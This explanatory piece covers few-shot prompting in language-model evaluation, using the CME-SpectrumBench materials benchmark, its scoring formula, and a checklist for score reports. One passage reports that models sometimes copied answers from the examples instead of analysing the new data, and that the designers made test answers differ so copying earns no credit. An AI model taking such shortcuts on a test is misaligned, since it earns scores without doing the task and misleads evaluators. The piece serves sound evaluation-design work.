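Zero-shot prompts rely on written instructions, so a skilled evaluator may get a better score from the same model than an unskilled one. *CME-SpectrumBench* (Wong, Tennyson and colleagues, 2026) uses examples to reduce this problem.

The benchmark has 190 questions about simulated measurements of materials. In one, the prompt contains four large tables of numbers and gives the Fermi energy (roughly, the highest energy of electrons in the material at very low temperature) for the first three as 2.71, 15.98 and 8.01 electronvolts. The model has to find the Fermi energy for the fourth. The instructions briefly define the problem but do not prescribe a method. They take up at most a few hundred tokens, while the examples take up about 100,000.

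Examples can also convey things that are hard to state. Some questions ask for a whole curve, and the solved examples show that the correct answer is smooth even when the measurements are noisy.

In early trials, models sometimes repeated an answer from the examples instead of analysing the new data. Wong and colleagues responded by making sure that no test answer matched an example answer. This does not stop a model from copying, but it stops copying from earning full marks. Partial credit is also small, because the score falls quickly with distance from the truth:

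score = γ² ÷ (error² + γ²)

For energies, γ is 0.003 electronvolts, so an answer that is off by 0.01 scores only 0.08.

Even with examples, scores depended on the evaluator's choices. The best score was 0.34 out of 1 when models had to answer directly and 0.46 when they could write and run code. In some of these tests, the models ran their code on the example data and compared the results with the given answers. The examples let the models check their method, which an instruction about the answer format could not do.

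Wong and colleagues could not isolate the effect of the number of examples, because adding more would have made the prompt much longer or forced them to use coarser data, and either change could affect the score. They therefore make a reasonable case for including examples in the benchmark, but its scores do not show how much the models learned from the examples.

### What a score report needs

To interpret a few-shot gain, a reader needs the exact prompts, including the instructions, the examples and their order, and whether the examples appear in one message or as earlier exchanges. The scoring method matters as much, including whether it uses letters or full answers, the response limit, and any reasoning setting.

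The report should also give the number of unreadable answers with and without examples, and the rule used to extract answers. If the rule can mistake a passing word or number for an answer, as some did on AG News and GSM8K, the evaluators should also check a sample of responses by hand, even if no answers were counted as unreadable.

The zero-shot comparison needs the same full instructions as the test for new capability. Several sets of examples, tested on the same questions, then show how far the result depends on one particular choice. For Model A, such a report might look like this:

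| Prompt | Unreadable answers out of 100 | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 30 | 56 |
| Full instructions | 3 | 77 |
| Full instructions and five examples, average of five sets | 0 | 80 |

Comparing only the first and last rows gives a gain of 24 points, but the middle row shows that instructions alone can provide 21 of them. If the five sets of examples scored 76, 78, 80, 82 and 84, the remaining three points are uncertain, because one set did worse than the instructions without examples.

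Information about how a model was trained would also help, since training affects both scores, but developers often omit it. Zhang et al., in *Position*, studied the narrower question of whether developers disclose how much their training data overlap with the test questions. The developers of only 9 of 30 models did so, either by publishing overlap figures or by releasing the training data.
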